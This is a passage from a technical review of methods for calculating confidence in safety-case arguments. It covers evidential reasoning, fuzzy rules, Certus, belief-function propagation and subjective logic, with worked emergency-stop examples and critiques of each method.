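The axioms exposed a defect in the original 1994 algorithm, which did not separate the gap from the reserve. Suppose two experts, each with a weight of 0.5, are both certain that a design is "excellent". The 1994 algorithm gives "excellent" 0.75 and reports the remaining 0.25 as ignorance, although neither expert had any doubt. The only way to avoid this was to give one item a weight of 1, which let that item dominate the result. The 2002 algorithm removes the 0.25 at the end and gives "excellent" a belief of 1.

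But the axioms don't single out the ER algorithm. Huynh and colleagues proved that a plain weighted average satisfies all four of them exactly, and so does a variant that uses Yager's rule in place of Dempster's. With equal weights, the three methods give these results for the emergency stop:

| Method | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER algorithm | 0.767 | 0.041 | 0.192 |
| Variant with Yager's rule | 0.747 | 0.040 | 0.213 |
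| Weighted average | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.250 |

Graydon and Holloway also use averaging to argue that satisfying the axioms, though desirable, does not show that a confidence figure deserves trust. The axioms mostly concern extreme cases, where all items agree or none uses a particular grade. Real safety evidence usually falls between these extremes, where the axioms allow many ways of combining it.

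### Separating importance from reliability

The ER algorithm uses a single weight for both a source's importance and its reliability, which can differ. A design review, for example, may be important to the claim but badly done. The ER rule, a 2013 extension, gives each source a reliability as well as a weight, and the weights no longer have to add up to 1.

The ER rule connects the ER algorithm with Dempster's rule. If the weight and reliability of each emergency-stop report are both 0.5, the ER rule gives 0.767 for the claim, the same as the ER algorithm. If they are all 0.9, it gives 0.872. If both reports are fully reliable, it gives 0.913, the same as Dempster's rule. The ER algorithm and Dempster's rule therefore differ in how far each report can settle the question on its own.

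When sources conflict severely, as Zadeh's two doctors do, the ER rule adds a sensitivity check in which the analyst lowers the reliabilities slightly below 1 and sees how the result changes. This resembles discounting each doctor by 1%, and the analyst still has to decide how reliable each source is. In *Generalized combination rule for evidential reasoning approach and Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence*, Du and Zhong criticise how the ER rule handles reliability and propose a more general rule that includes Dempster's rule and the ER approach as special cases.

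### Scoring safety evidence with a questionnaire

Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, brought the ER algorithm into safety cases. Their method deals with the link between a claim and one item of evidence. In their example, the claim is that the developers have identified and recorded all hazards of "System X", and the evidence is a hazard log, which lists the known hazards.

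Confidence in the hazard log has two branches, trustworthiness and appropriateness. Trustworthiness covers the people who produced the log, their methods and tools, whether its content has the required structure, and how well similar evidence has served in the past. Appropriateness covers whether a hazard log is the right kind of evidence for the claim and whether this log fulfils that role. Nair and colleagues took these factors from interviews with safety experts and checked them against 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries.

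At the bottom of each branch are questions. The assessor answers each one on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "absolutely" and adds a confidence from 0 to 1. The method gives that confidence to the chosen answer as belief and leaves the rest unassigned. The worked example uses four questions about the people behind the hazard log:

| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone other than the log's developer verify it? | Yes | 0.8 |
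| Does the log identify the team's manager, so that a reader can confirm the team's independence? | Absolutely | 1 |
| Are there records of who attended the hazard workshops? | Maybe | 0.5 |
| Is there information on the competence of the staff? | Yes | 0.8 |

The ER algorithm, with equal weights, merges the answers to the first two questions into a rating for independence: 0.364 for "yes", 0.545 for "absolutely" and 0.091 unassigned. The other two questions produce a rating for competence: 0.231 for "maybe", 0.462 for "yes" and 0.308 unassigned. Merging the two ratings gives the trustworthiness of the log. At this point the method renames the five answers as confidence levels from "very low" to "very high":

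| Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.452 | 0.281 | 0.168 |

Graydon and Holloway repeated the calculation in a spreadsheet and got the same figures, but the method goes wrong when it converts them into words. Nair and colleagues take the "median" of the distribution to be 0.099 and conclude that the log's trustworthiness is "medium". Graydon and Holloway point out that taking the middle of the five grades will always give "medium". The proper median is the grade at which the running total of belief passes one half. Here it is "high", whether all the unassigned belief goes to the lowest grade or to the highest.

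Nair and colleagues also conclude from the 0.099 that the assessor has "very low" confidence in the assessment. But 0.099 is only the belief in one grade. The assessor assigned 83% of the belief to some grade, so the unassigned 0.168 is a much better measure of how incomplete the assessment is.

Decision analysts also summarise such a result by giving each grade a value, say 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and calculating the average. For the hazard log, the average is 0.67 if all the unassigned belief goes to the worst grade and 0.84 if it all goes to the best. The difference shows how much the missing answers could affect the average, although analysts also have to justify the values they give the grades.

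The questions can cause a more serious error than the arithmetic. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who are known to be hopelessly incompetent. They work independently, a manager has documented that they do, their training is on record, and there is plenty of information on their competence, all of it bad. An assessor could truthfully answer "absolutely" to all four questions, and the method would rate the trustworthiness of their hazard log as very high. Checklist questions are often about whether a document exists, because that is easy to verify, but a confidence calculation must take into account what the document contains.

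Building the argument also takes some effort. Graydon and Holloway count at least 51 GSN elements for a single item of evidence. Nair and colleagues wrote a prototype tool, EviCA, that draws the argument automatically, shows belief in each grade as a bar chart and marks unassigned belief in red. Most of the safety experts they surveyed valued the option to record doubt.

### Fuzzy sets and if-then rules

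Nair and colleagues call a confidence of up to 60% "medium" and one from 60% to 80% "high". A small change in an assessor's confidence, from 59% to 61%, therefore moves it into a different category. Fuzzy sets avoid such jumps by letting a value belong partly to a category.

A fuzzy set has a membership function μ, which gives each value a degree of membership from 0 to 1. For example, "high" confidence could have full membership from 0.6 to 0.8. Its membership would fall linearly to 0 at 0.5 on the lower side and at 0.9 on the upper side, where "very high" applies instead. A confidence of 0.7 is "high" to degree 1, while 0.55 is "high" to degree 0.5 and perhaps "medium" to degree 0.5.

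Analysts use fuzzy terms in if-then rules, such as "if the failure is likely and its consequence is serious, then safety is poor". The strength of this rule is the smaller of the degrees to which its two conditions hold or, in some systems, the product of those degrees. If a failure rate lies between "likely" and "unlikely", the rules for both terms apply partly, and the result changes gradually as the rate changes.

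*A review of applications of fuzzy sets to safety and reliability engineering* (Kabir and Papadopoulos, 2018) describes fuzzy versions of most standard safety methods, including fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. In a fuzzy fault tree, for example, an engineer can enter a component's failure probability as "about 1 in 1,000" instead of an exact value.

### Rating the safety of cranes and ships

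Fuzzy sets and evidential reasoning were combined in marine engineering to analyse safety. Ships and offshore cranes are often made to order, so there is no prototype to test, and there may be little data on how often their parts fail. Wang, Yang and Sen (1995) proposed a method for such cases in *Safety analysis and synthesis using fuzzy sets and evidential reasoning*. Wang had developed it in a doctoral thesis, *Formal Safety Analysis Methods and Their Application to the Design Process* (1994), and demonstrated the thesis's methods on the hydraulic system of an offshore crane.

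The analyst describes each possible failure in words, using three quantities: its likelihood, the severity of its consequences, and the probability that it leads to those consequences. Each word is a fuzzy set over a common list of numbered categories. The method combines the three sets into a fuzzy safety score. It then compares this score with the fuzzy sets for a few safety expressions, such as "poor" and "good", and gives more belief to the expressions that resemble it more closely. The result is a graded rating for the failure. An early form of the evidential reasoning (ER) algorithm combines the ratings of individual failures into a rating for each component, then for each subsystem, and finally for the whole system.

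Wang offered this as an alternative when numerical data are missing, not as a replacement for probability. The thesis also analyses the crane with numerical failure rates, and one simulation put its hoist system's availability at 99.12% over 10,000 hours. In a later framework for ship safety, Wang used the same combination of methods to merge several analysts' judgments. Wang and Yang, in *A Subjective Safety and Cost Based Decision Model for Assessing Safety Requirements*, applied these methods to requirements for safety-critical software and included the requirements' cost.

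The next step was to use explicit if-then rules. Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Engineering system safety analysis and synthesis using the fuzzy rule-based evidential reasoning*, first estimate the safety of each part with fuzzy rules and then merge the estimates with evidential reasoning. In this approach, a rule can spread its conclusion over several grades. Suppose a hydraulic hose can leak, the consequence would be serious, and two rules apply:

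- If a leak is likely and its consequence is serious, safety is "poor" with belief 0.7 and "fair" with belief 0.3.
- If a leak is unlikely and its consequence is serious, safety is "fair" with belief 0.6 and "good" with belief 0.4.

The rules and figures in this example are invented. If the leak rate fits "likely" to degree 0.75 and "unlikely" to degree 0.25, these degrees become the weights of the two rules. The ER algorithm then assigns 0.60 to "poor", 0.36 to "fair" and 0.04 to "good".

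An engineer can read such rules and disagree with them one at a time, which is harder with a formula. But if each of the three inputs has five possible terms, a complete set has 125 rules, and experts have to supply the beliefs in every one.

### Certus

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) apply fuzzy sets directly to confidence in an assurance case. Certus is a small programming language for annotating an argument diagram. They designed it partly because people misread numbers. A manager may ask why 0.93 is acceptable when 0.92 is not, or may take a confidence of 0.93 to mean that the system has a 7% chance of failing.

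The writer of the case labels each item of evidence with one of seven terms: "zero", "very low", "low", "med", "high", "very high" or "certain". Diemert and Weber introduce the idea with the definition of "high" given earlier, which has full membership from 0.6 to 0.8. "Zero" and "certain" are exact. Writers can also define their own terms.

The writer then attaches a rule to each claim. A rule is a list of cases, and Certus applies the first one that matches. For the emergency stop, suppose the assessor rates confidence from the tests "high" and from the design review "med". One possible rule makes the claim "high" if the tests are at least "high" and the review is at least "med", and otherwise gives it the lower of the two ratings. Here the claim is "high". A stricter colleague could require "high" from both, and anyone reading the rules could see where the two disagree.

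To check the conditions, Certus has to compare fuzzy sets, and it has several operators for this:

- *A* "is" *B* if *A* fits inside *B*, meaning that no value belongs to *A* more than it belongs to *B*.
- *A* "contains" *B* if *B* fits inside *A*.
- *A* "overlaps" *B* if at least one value belongs partly to both.
- *A* is "greater than" *B* if *A* has the higher position on the scale.

For the position, Certus uses a formula by Ronald Yager:

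*F*(*A*) = ∫₀¹ *M*(*A*_α) dα

Here *A*_α is the set of values whose membership in *A* is at least α, and *M* is the mean of those values. For "high", the values with full membership run from 0.6 to 0.8, and those with a membership of at least 0.5 run from 0.55 to 0.85. The mean is 0.7 at every level, so the position is 0.7. Diemert and Weber note that the formula can put sets with unusual shapes in the wrong order.

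Writing a rule for every claim would be tedious, so Certus also has a built-in macro called FUSE. It numbers the seven terms from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the numbers of the terms being combined and rounds down. For the emergency stop, "high" (4) and "med" (3) average 3.5, so FUSE gives "med", whereas the rule above gives "high".

Rounding the average down is cautious, sometimes extremely so. One "med" item with ten "high" items still gives "med", because the average of 3.9 rounds down. Two "high" items give "high", so agreement between independent sources never increases confidence. FUSE can also hide conflict, because "certain" and "zero" average to "med", the same result as two "med" reports.

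Diemert and Weber's main example is a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to the traffic ahead. One rule limits the confidence gained from inspecting the source code to "high", however thorough the inspection. Another rule combines two subclaims, first that the cruise control behaves well in the situations the engineers know about, and second that it has no unknown interactions with other systems in the car. If confidence in the second subclaim is at least "high", the parent claim gets the same confidence as the first. Otherwise it gets the lower of the two. Fixed weights cannot express this rule, because the importance of one subclaim depends on how well the evidence supports the other. Certus can also handle defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim.

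The rules are easier to inspect than the formulas behind most other methods, but they can become long. FUSE expands into an explicit list of cases. With seven terms, covering every combination takes 49 cases for two items and 343 for three. Diemert and Weber have built a proof of concept and say they still need studies with practitioners.

Certus has no standard term for "we do not know". "Zero" means no confidence in the claim, whether because the evidence is bad or because there is none. A writer could define "unknown" as a set to which every value from 0 to 1 belongs fully. Its position on the scale would then be 0.5, the same as for a "med" centred on that value, so the "greater than" operator could not distinguish ignorance from moderate confidence. FUSE has no number for such a term.

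### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Words have clear advantages over numbers when the evidence is mostly expert judgment. An engineer who calls a design review "good" may have no basis for choosing between 0.6 and 0.7, so asking for a figure adds false precision. But fuzzy methods need exact numbers too, because somebody has to decide, for example, that "high" begins at 0.5 and reaches full membership at 0.6. An organisation can at least make this decision once, openly, and use it in all its safety cases, though two assessors may still mean different things by "high".

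A deeper objection is that the method confuses degrees of truth with degrees of belief. In the hose example, the engineers might know the leak rate exactly, in which case the 0.75 means only that this rate is a borderline case of "likely". Yet the method turns the 0.75 into a weight, and the ER algorithm turns the weight into belief that safety is "poor". The final 0.60 looks the same as the rating of an assessor who has hardly any data. The 0.7 and 0.3 in the first rule are ambiguous in the same way, because the expert who wrote them may have been unsure, or may have thought that such a system is somewhere between "poor" and "fair". The confusion also affects the arithmetic, since taking the smaller of two degrees is a reasonable convention for degrees of truth but not for probabilities.

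In *The evidential reasoning approach for MADA under both probabilistic and fuzzy uncertainties*, Yang, Wang and colleagues treat ignorance and vagueness as separate kinds of uncertainty and extend the ER approach to cover both. Certus avoids the simplest form of confusion between the two, because its scale measures confidence and its membership functions describe only how well a word fits a point on that scale. But FUSE ignores the membership functions and uses only the order of the terms, so seven plain labels in the same order would give the same results.

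More testing can reduce ignorance about the leak rate, but it cannot make the term "likely" less vague. An analyst can separate the effects of ignorance and vagueness by repeating the calculation with different inputs. If the engineers know only that the leak rate lies between a clear case of "likely" and a value halfway to "unlikely", belief in "poor" ranges from 0.70 down to 0.32. Better data on leaks would narrow that range, but each calculation would still spread belief over several grades until someone defined the terms more sharply or rewrote the rules.

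## How is belief carried from the evidence up to the top claim?

The methods described so far merge several reports or ratings of the same thing. In a safety case, belief also has to pass between different claims, for instance from "the emergency stop works as specified" to "the machine is safe to operate". Nešić (2021) describes the usual aim, which is that the assessor can treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a preset threshold. The analyst calculates belief upwards from the evidence and has to choose a rule at each claim.

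### The rule depends on the argument

The claim "the emergency stop protects the operator" needs two subclaims, that the stop works as specified and that the specification is correct. Suppose the assessor gives each subclaim three masses, which are the belief for it, the belief against it and the uncommitted belief. The masses are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for the stop and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the specification.

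Dempster's rule would treat these as two reports on one question and give 0.977 for the parent claim, more than either subclaim has. That cannot be right, because a stop that meets a wrong specification may protect nobody. The evidence establishes the parent claim only where it establishes both subclaims:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

It refutes the parent claim where it refutes at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.1) = 0.145

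The remaining 0.135 is uncommitted. The subclaims concern different questions, so any combination of answers is possible and there is no conflict to remove. Like Dempster's rule, the calculation assumes that the evidence for one subclaim is independent of the evidence for the other.

The same six numbers give quite different results in other arguments. Suppose the machine has a stop button and a light curtain, a row of beams that halts the machine when someone reaches through it. If either device is enough on its own, the parent claim is false only if both subclaims are false. If instead the parent claim is a list of ten requirements and each subclaim covers five of them, averaging their numbers seems reasonable.

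| How the subclaims support the parent | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent needs both | 0.720 | 0.145 | 0.135 |
| Each covers half of the parent | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Both repeat the parent claim (Dempster's rule) | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Either is enough | 0.980 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

GSN draws all four arguments with the same arrows, so the analyst has to work out from the wording which one the writer meant. A wrong choice can matter more than any plausible error in the masses.

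### Verbal ratings and warrants

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, developed one of the first sets of rules that distinguishes between types of argument. They wanted to make expert judgment explicit, so that an assessment relies on judgment only where people judge well. In their method, Visual Assessment of Arguments, the assessor does not enter masses. For each basic item, the assessor chooses a decision and a level of confidence in that decision. The decisions are "rejectable", "opposable", "tolerable" and "acceptable", with values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Confidence has six levels from "lack of confidence" to "for sure", with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The masses follow from the two values:

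belief = confidence × decision

disbelief = confidence × (1 − decision)

uncommitted = 1 − confidence

For example, "with high confidence tolerable" has a confidence of 0.6 and a decision of 2/3, which gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The full method also adjusts the values with scaling functions that Cyra and Górski fitted to the judgments of 31 students.

These two questions are easy to answer, but the conversion makes a debatable assumption. If an assessor is certain that an item is "tolerable", the conversion assigns a mass of 0.67 for the claim and 0.33 against it, leaving nothing uncommitted. But the assessor may only have meant that the item is good enough but not excellent, which is a judgment of quality rather than evidence against the claim. The fuzzy methods have the same trouble separating degrees of truth from degrees of belief.

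Each argument can also have a warrant, a statement of why the premises support the conclusion, and the assessor rates it like any other item. There are four types of argument:

- In a complementary argument, each premise covers part of the conclusion. One example concerns the information that patients supply to a health platform through devices, a questionnaire and product codes. The rule takes a weighted average of the premises and multiplies it by belief in the warrant.
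- In an alternative argument, several separate arguments support the same conclusion.
- In a "necessary and sufficient condition list", the conclusion is true if all the premises are true and false if any of them is false.
- In a "sufficient condition list", a false premise makes the argument useless but does not refute the conclusion.

The emergency stop shows why the last two differ. Suppose the specification requires the machine to halt within 0.5 seconds and it takes 0.6. The stop does not work as specified, but it may still protect the operator. If we treat the argument as a list of merely sufficient conditions, the 0.145 against the parent claim becomes uncommitted and the result is (0.72, 0, 0.28).

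For necessary and sufficient conditions, Graydon and Holloway reproduce the formulas, in which *w* is the belief in the warrant:

Bel(conclusion) = *w* × Π Bel(premise)

Pl(conclusion) = 1 − *w* × (1 − Π Pl(premise))

When the warrant is certain, the emergency-stop example gives 0.72, 0.145 and 0.135 as before. With *w* = 0.9, it gives 0.648, 0.131 and 0.222. Doubt about the reasoning moves a tenth of the belief on each side to the uncommitted part, as discounting does for an unreliable source.

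The method then turns the result back into words. The confidence is belief plus disbelief, and the decision is belief divided by that sum. Without the scaling functions, (0.72, 0.145, 0.135) has a confidence of 0.865 and a decision of 0.832. The nearest confidence level is "very high". The decision lies almost exactly between "tolerable" and "acceptable" and rounds to "tolerable" by a margin of 0.002, which a reader can't tell from the words alone.

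### Evidence that covers part of a claim

Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, proposed a method for reviewers of safety cases, which the US Food and Drug Administration was then preparing to request for some medical devices. For each item of evidence, the reviewer judges how strongly they believe that it is sufficient to support its claim, and how strongly they believe that it is insufficient. Asking for both judgments is meant to counter confirmation bias. They cite the example of Britain's Nimrod military aircraft. The writers and reviewers of its safety case assumed that it was safe because of its past record, and missed the design flaws that led to the loss of one aircraft.

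The rules depend on how much of the claim each item of evidence covers. Ayoub and colleagues use the claim that a system satisfies ten safety requirements, with formal verification (a mathematical proof) and testing as the evidence. Suppose the masses are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for the verification and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for the tests. Dempster's rule combines the two sets of masses for each requirement that both items cover, while a requirement covered by only one takes that item's masses. The masses for the claim are the average over all ten requirements.

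| Type | Verified | Tested | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 1–10 | 1–10 | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Containment | 1–4 | 1–10 | 0.626 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| Overlap | 1–4 | 4–10 | 0.591 | 0.161 | 0.247 |
| Disjoint | 1–3 | 4–10 | 0.560 | 0.170 | 0.270 |

Splitting the evidence in this way assumes that belief in a whole test campaign applies equally to every requirement in it. The argument type may also depend on an assumption noted at the edge of the diagram. In one example, the claim that some hardware has no systematic flaw has two supports, an established design and tests that found no flaws. Both seem to cover the whole claim, so the argument starts as "alternative". But an attached assumption states that the tests will reveal all wiring and configuration errors. If an expert thinks they would reveal only 80% of flaws, the tests cover 0.8 of the claim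 and the argument becomes "containment".

Any part of the claim that no evidence covers counts as a missing support with all its belief uncommitted. This has a large effect in their main example, whose top claim is that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. The argument lists three hazards but addresses only two:

1. Formal verification supports the elimination of hazard 1 with a belief of 0.8. A fault tree analysis and tests support the claim about hazard 2 with 0.815, which the reviewer reduces to 0.652 because the justification for the acceptable failure rate covers only 80% of cases.
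2. The average of the two is 0.726. As nothing addresses hazard 3, belief falls by a third to 0.484.
3. The argument treats hazards one at a time, and the reviewer thinks that combinations of hazards account for 30% of the problem. Belief falls to 0.339.
4. The reviewer believes that the developers overlooked three further hazards, so the list contains only half of them. Belief falls to 0.169, with 0.022 against the claim and 0.809 uncommitted.

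Ayoub and colleagues expect a reviewer to reject this argument, and the developer can see from the steps where to improve it. But the averaging has the same weakness as in the ER algorithm. If safety requires every hazard to be under control, the missing evidence for hazard 3 should reduce belief in the top claim to zero, and averaging does not do this.

They deliberately left out arguments of this kind. In their view, every premise of a safety case should contribute something, and no single premise should be able to bring down the whole argument. If one can, the reviewer may check it and reject the case without calculating anything. This works when a premise is plainly false. It is less helpful when a reviewer has moderate doubts about several hazards and no single doubt justifies rejection, because averaging does not let the doubts accumulate. Multiplication lets them accumulate, though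 perhaps too strongly, and Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples to both approaches.

### Doubt about the inference

Even perfect premises may not establish a conclusion. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, from a research group in Toulouse, criticised earlier belief-function work for neglecting confidence in the inferences, although the warrants of Cyra and Górski already did part of the job. Its simplest rule multiplies confidence in a premise by a factor *p* for confidence in the inference. A premise with a confidence of 0.9 and an inference with *p* = 0.8 give 0.72. For two alternative premises *B* and *C*, with factors *p* and *q* and confidences *g*(*B*) and *g*(*C*), the conclusion's confidence is

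*p* *g*(*B*) + *q* *g*(*C*) − *p* *q* *g*(*B*) *g*(*C*).

This first model had only belief and uncommitted belief, so an assessor could not record evidence against a claim. This restriction made the mathematics compatible with Bayesian network software but ruled out cases like the reviewers' worry about the relay. The group's later work, which LAAS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* summarises, uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019) uses Dempster's rule to derive propagation rules for one, two or any number of premises.

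Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write the link between premises and conclusion as logical expressions and give each expression its own mass. With a single premise, there are two expressions to consider. One is "if the premise is true, the conclusion is true", with a mass of *p*. The other is "if the premise is false, the conclusion is false", with a mass of *q*. If the premise has belief *b* and disbelief *d*, Dempster's rule gives the conclusion

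belief = *b* × *p* and disbelief = *d* × *q*,

with the rest uncommitted. The two factors can differ widely. If a test campaign finds no fault, that may be a good reason to think the stop works. If someone discovers that the campaign was worthless, that is hardly a reason to think the stop is broken, so *q* should be close to zero.

Cyra and Górski's warrant cannot express this difference, because it multiplies belief and disbelief by the same number. In the emergency-stop argument, suppose a working stop and a correct specification together establish protection with a mass of 0.9. A wrong specification also refutes protection with a mass of 0.9, but failure to meet the specification refutes it with only 0.5, since a slightly slow stop may still be fast enough. Belief in the parent claim is then 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. Disbelief is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)(1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.113, compared with 0.131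 under the earlier single warrant of 0.9. The remaining 0.239 is uncommitted.

According to Herd and colleagues, the Toulouse model distinguishes simple, conjunctive, disjunctive and hybrid arguments. All except the simple type include both a link from each premise to the conclusion and a link from all the premises together. A hybrid argument suits the common case where each premise gives some support alone but the premises give more together.

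This approach requires people to supply more numbers. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* asks experts for a decision on each lowest-level claim and their confidence in it, as Cyra and Górski do, and converts the answers into masses. *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2022) used a questionnaire, which Christophe Gabreau answered for the GSN argument in its case study. His answers show that experts can answer such questions about a real argument, but one respondent cannot show whether different experts would agree.

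A simple way to obtain the factors for a link is to ask the expert to rate the conclusion twice, first assuming that the premise is certainly true and then assuming that it is certainly false. With *n* premises there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, so five premises need 32 ratings. The analyst can reduce this number by asking only about each premise alone and all of them together, but then has to assume that the ratings for intermediate combinations follow from these answers.

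The group itself has doubts about the numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* describes them as "often a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and proposes a substitute, which Idmessaoud and colleagues developed further in 2024. The substitute uses only the order of the levels, and takes minimums and maximums where the numerical method multiplies and adds. An expert who knows only that one report is stronger than another therefore doesn't have to make up how much stronger it is. However, taking minimums doesn't accumulate doubt, so ten slightly doubtful premises are no worse than one.

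### Opinions and counts of evidence

In Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, an opinion (*b*, *d*, *u*, *a*) consists of the same three numbers, here called belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and a base rate. It also yields an ordinary probability:

*P* = *b* + *a* × *u*

With a base rate of 0.5, the emergency-stop tests give 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the design review gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75.

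Unlike a plain mass function, an opinion corresponds to an amount of evidence. If there are *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, the analyst adds a constant *W*, called the prior weight, to get the total *T* = *r* + *s* + *W*. Belief is then the favourable share of this total, *r*/*T*, disbelief is the unfavourable share, *s*/*T*, and uncertainty is what remains, *W*/*T*.

The prior weight determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence arrives. Analysts usually set it to 2 for a true-or-false claim. Eight favourable observations then give the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), the same as for the test campaign. With *W* = 10, the same eight observations would give a belief of only 0.44.

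Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how credible each possible value of an unknown probability is. Its parameters are α = *r* + *aW* and β = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*, its mean is the probability *P*, and it narrows as evidence accumulates. When *r* and *s* are both zero and the base rate is 0.5, the curve is flat. Bishop and colleagues started from the same flat curve, so the Beta distribution for their 4,602 failure-free demands reproduces their 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The belief in the corresponding opinion is 4,602/4,604 = 0.9996, but this measures how strongly the record supports success on a demand, not confidence in the "1 in 1,000" claim.

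Counts are easy to interpret for repeated demands, but harder to interpret for a claim such as "the specification is correct", which is either true or false. The design review's opinion of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) corresponds to four favourable observations and two-thirds of an unfavourable one, but the reviewers made no such observations. In this case the counts only describe how much weight the assessor gives to the review.

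Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases using the Beta Distribution*, brought this idea to safety arguments. They consider the Beta distribution a more natural way to represent human opinion than the truncated normal curves in some Bayesian network tools, because it can be flat or lopsided. The curve drawn for a given opinion depends on the convention used. Graydon and Holloway found that the group's 2015 calculations used an early version of Jøsang's formulas, which turns an opinion of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into seven favourable and two unfavourable observations. The later version turns the same opinion into fourteen and four, which gives a narrower curve that looks more precise.

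Some tools count reasons for doubt, or defeaters, instead of observations. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes an implementation of Duan and colleagues' method in the modelling tool AutoFOCUS. In its example, the developers have ruled out 15 of the 29 defeaters for the top claim. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) explains that belief rises and disbelief falls as developers rule out more defeaters. Entering the 14 remaining defeaters as unfavourable observations, with *W* = 2, would give (0.48, 0.45, 0.06). This is appropriate if those doubts turned out to be justified, but if nobody has looked into them yet, most of the 0.45 disbelief should be uncommitted.

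### Fusing two opinions on one claim

When two independent sources give opinions on the same claim, cumulative fusion adds their observations. The emergency-stop tests count as eight favourable observations, and the design review adds four favourable ones and 0.67 unfavourable ones. With the prior weight of 2, the total is 14.67, so the fused opinion has a belief of 12/14.67. The same result follows directly from the opinions:

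*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

*d* = (*d*₁*u*₂ + *d*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

*u* = *u*₁*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

Adding the counts of favourable and unfavourable observations gives about (0.818, 0.045, 0.136). Averaging fusion, which Herd and colleagues recommend for dependent evidence, averages the counts instead. The claim then has six favourable observations and a third of an unfavourable one, which gives (0.72, 0.04, 0.24).

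Dempster's rule gave 0.913 for the same two reports because it treats the 0.8 as the chance that the test campaign settles the question. Cumulative fusion treats the campaign as a modest sample and adds any second modest sample to it. If an independent repeat of the tests gives the same result, belief rises from 0.8 to 0.96 under Dempster's rule but only to 0.889 under cumulative fusion. If the "repeat" is a copy of the first report, averaging fusion correctly leaves belief at 0.8.

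Cumulative fusion does not solve the problem of conflict. If two reports put 0.9 on opposite sides, it gives the same result as Dempster's rule, (0.47, 0.47, 0.05). It treats each report as 18 observations. An uncertainty of 0.05 would be reasonable for a coin that has landed heads 18 times in 36 tosses, but not for two confident sources when at least one must be wrong.

### Why subjective logic gives more than 0.72

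To combine different claims that must all be true, subjective logic uses binomial multiplication. Disbelief is the same as in the plain product, but belief depends on the base rates:

*b* = *b*₁*b*₂ + [(1 − *a*₁) *a*₂ *b*₁ *u*₂ + *a*₁ (1 − *a*₂) *u*₁ *b*₂] / (1 − *a*₁*a*₂)

For the stop and its specification, with base rates of 0.5, belief is 0.72 + 0.043 = 0.763, disbelief is 0.145 and uncertainty is 0.092.

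The extra 0.043 comes from cases where the evidence establishes one subclaim and leaves the other open. These cases have a total mass of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.13, all of which the plain product leaves uncommitted. Subjective logic gives the open subclaim a probability of one half, so in these cases both subclaims are true with a probability of one half. But the combined claim has a base rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so leaving the whole 0.13 uncommitted would give that claim a probability of only one quarter in these cases. The operator therefore moves a third of the 0.13 to belief and leaves two-thirds uncommitted, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

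The adjustment keeps the probabilities consistent. The stop has a probability of 0.925 and the specification 0.85, and their product is 0.786. The combined opinion also gives 0.786 (0.763 + 0.25 × 0.092), whereas the plain product with a base rate of 0.25 would give 0.754.

But part of the "belief" now comes from the base rates rather than the evidence. With base rates of 0.1, belief would be 0.732, and with 0.9 it would be 0.782. In the extreme case, where the evidence fully establishes one subclaim and there is none about the other, the plain product gives zero belief that both are true, while binomial multiplication with base rates of 0.5 gives one third. It would be a mistake here to read *b* as "how much the evidence supports the claim", so it is safer to report the base rates next to the result.

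When either of two claims is enough, the operator is co-multiplication, which makes the same kind of adjustment to disbelief instead of belief. For the button and the light curtain, belief stays at 0.98 and disbelief rises from 0.005 to 0.008.

### From single steps to a whole argument

Duan and colleagues illustrated their method in 2015 with an airport X-ray scanner. The top claim is "All causes of overradiation have been eliminated". The supporting claims are that the software operates as intended and that a timer interlock operates correctly. Formal verification and tests support the software claim, and fault tree analysis and tests support the interlock claim. Fusing each pair of opinions gives about (0.70, 0.22, 0.08) for the software and (0.81, 0.15, 0.04) for the interlock. Joining the two claims with a logical "or" then gives (0.94, 0.03, 0.02) for the top claim.

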